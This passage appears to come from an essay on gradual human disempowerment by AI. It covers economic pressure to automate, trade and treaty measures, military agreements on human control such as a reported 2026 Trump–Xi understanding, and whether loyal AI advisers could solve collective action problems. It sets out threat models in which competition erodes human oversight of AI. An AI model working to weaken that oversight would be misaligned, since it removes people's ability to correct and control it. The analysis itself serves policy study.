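Changing the tax system would help much less. Employers pay taxes and meet legal obligations for workers that they mostly avoid by using AI, and Kulveit and his co-authors count this among the pressures to automate. But if the twelve buyers had paid no tax, the same take-home pay would still have cost the company $900,000 a year, more than four times the $200,000 that the system costs.

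Foreign rivals are the main difficulty. The EU now charges importers of steel and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them, so that European producers don't lose business because they pay for their own emissions. A government could likewise charge importers of pumps made without human oversight. But officials can estimate the carbon emitted in making a tonne of steel much more easily than they can tell whether a foreign buyer understands the orders she approves.

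A treaty can also put countries that stay out at a disadvantage. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every country eventually did. Relatively few companies made those chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. Mowshowitz argues that limiting the use of AI would be far harder than pausing its development, because so many companies, governments and individuals would want to use it. He sees little reason to expect countries to agree on limits to AI use if they cannot agree even on a pause.

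### What human control costs an army

Armies care mostly about time. A ship's radar might first detect a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away, and at 850 metres a second the missile arrives in 29 seconds. An officer who needs ten seconds to approve each shot could deal with two such missiles but not with ten. Since around 1980, navies have therefore used guns that can fire automatically. An invasion takes weeks to prepare, so waiting for a president to approve it adds almost no delay. An army could therefore leave the largest decisions to people with little disadvantage, but might lose battles if people also had to make thousands of small ones.

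A slow human is sometimes an advantage. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm.

Competing governments have so far agreed to keep people in charge mainly where doing so gives up little advantage. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him saying that the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy, and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. An army could follow this rule and still leave most decisions to machines once the fighting had started.

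VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the meeting included the agreement. Kitsch Liao, an expert on China at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He thinks wartime commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

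Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The talks work by consensus, so any single country could have blocked it. Participants will keep discussing possible rules until 2028.

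The United States and China have also agreed to meet regularly to discuss AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements from September. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models and for keeping human judgement in command. But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His statement is fairly direct evidence that competition weakens safeguards.

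Rivals have given up expensive weapons before. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to check. It would be harder for inspectors to check whether an officer had thought about a machine's recommendation before approving it. National law may sometimes be stricter than anything rivals can agree on. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* describes a military surveillance case in which national law makes people responsible for lethal decisions. They must therefore do more than monitor the system, however capable it becomes, though the country has not yet had to keep to that law while losing a war.

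### Countries that take different paths

Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds and societies to develop in different directions, because the United States, the EU and China have largely incompatible institutions. The EU's tradition of protecting workers may help it absorb job losses, while the Communist Party can tightly control how companies use AI in China. He therefore disagrees with Kulveit and his co-authors, who expect AI to spread in much the same way everywhere and to cause a "global and permanent" loss of human influence.

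The sceptic's case would be much stronger if each region could keep or lose human control independently of the others. A region that kept people in charge would still have people who knew how to run things, and voters elsewhere could see that human control was possible. If three regions each had an independent 30 per cent chance of losing human control, the chance of all three losing it would be only 2.7 per cent.

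But these regions compete. Suppose one keeps people in charge and grows by 2 per cent a year, while another hands its decisions to AI and grows by 10 per cent. If they started at the same size, after 30 years the cautious region would be 80 per cent richer than when it began, but its rival would be nearly ten times its size. The cautious region's people might be content unless the rival threatened them. The EU has already faced this kind of pressure. It postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI as part of a drive to simplify its rules and make European companies more competitive.

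For more than two centuries, Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns kept out most foreign trade and made few improvements to its guns. American warships arrived in 1853, and the following year Japan agreed to open two ports. It stayed independent, but largely by adopting its rivals' industry and weapons. So a country can stay different from its rivals for a long time if they cannot reach it or do not care to, which is less likely when they trade with it every day.

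Societies have often corrected themselves in time, but Jedlička warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from cases that turned out well. He sees no guarantee that humanity will be as lucky with AI that is smarter than people.

### Whether better advisers make agreement easier

AI might help rivals reach agreements they cannot reach today. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes problems in which everyone's interests mostly align, such as developing a common AI platform, from races in which they conflict. AI advisers should make the first kind easier to solve by finding arrangements that suit everyone. The pump makers are in a race, but a monitoring system they all trusted could perhaps check, without revealing business secrets, that each had switched off its AI.

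In the online replies to Mowshowitz's review, one participant argued that the right kind of AI would solve disempowerment by acting as an extension of its user, more like prosthetic legs than a sedan chair carried by other people. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that even if everybody had a completely loyal AI representative, the representatives might not be able to solve collective action problems in people's favour. He was not certain, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

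He gave the example of several small states in an arms race, each with a superhuman AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race, or they might rush to make binding commitments before the others did. If two states each bound themselves to accept at least 60 per cent of the gains, they could not reach a deal, however clever their diplomats were. A state with a less sophisticated diplomat might also refuse a complicated agreement to share power, fearing that it would eventually lose out.

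His other example was a troop of monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of them have human representatives who sincerely work on their behalf. But other people in the city care only about growth or security, and they create wealth faster because they have no monkeys to look after. Companies keep bidding for the forest and the government keeps taxing it, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell their land, and then go broke paying rent. He admitted the analogy was complicated and invited people to say where it breaks down. One weakness is that the monkeys never had any say in the city's laws, whereas people start with all of the votes.

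Experiments with people give the optimists some support. Freeman (2020) found that groups with higher general and social intelligence managed a shared resource better. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) found that more intelligent players cooperated more when they played a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with the same partner. But the participants in both experiments were roughly equal, and each needed the others' cooperation to do well. Neither condition would hold between a government with the best AI available and citizens whose work it no longer needed.
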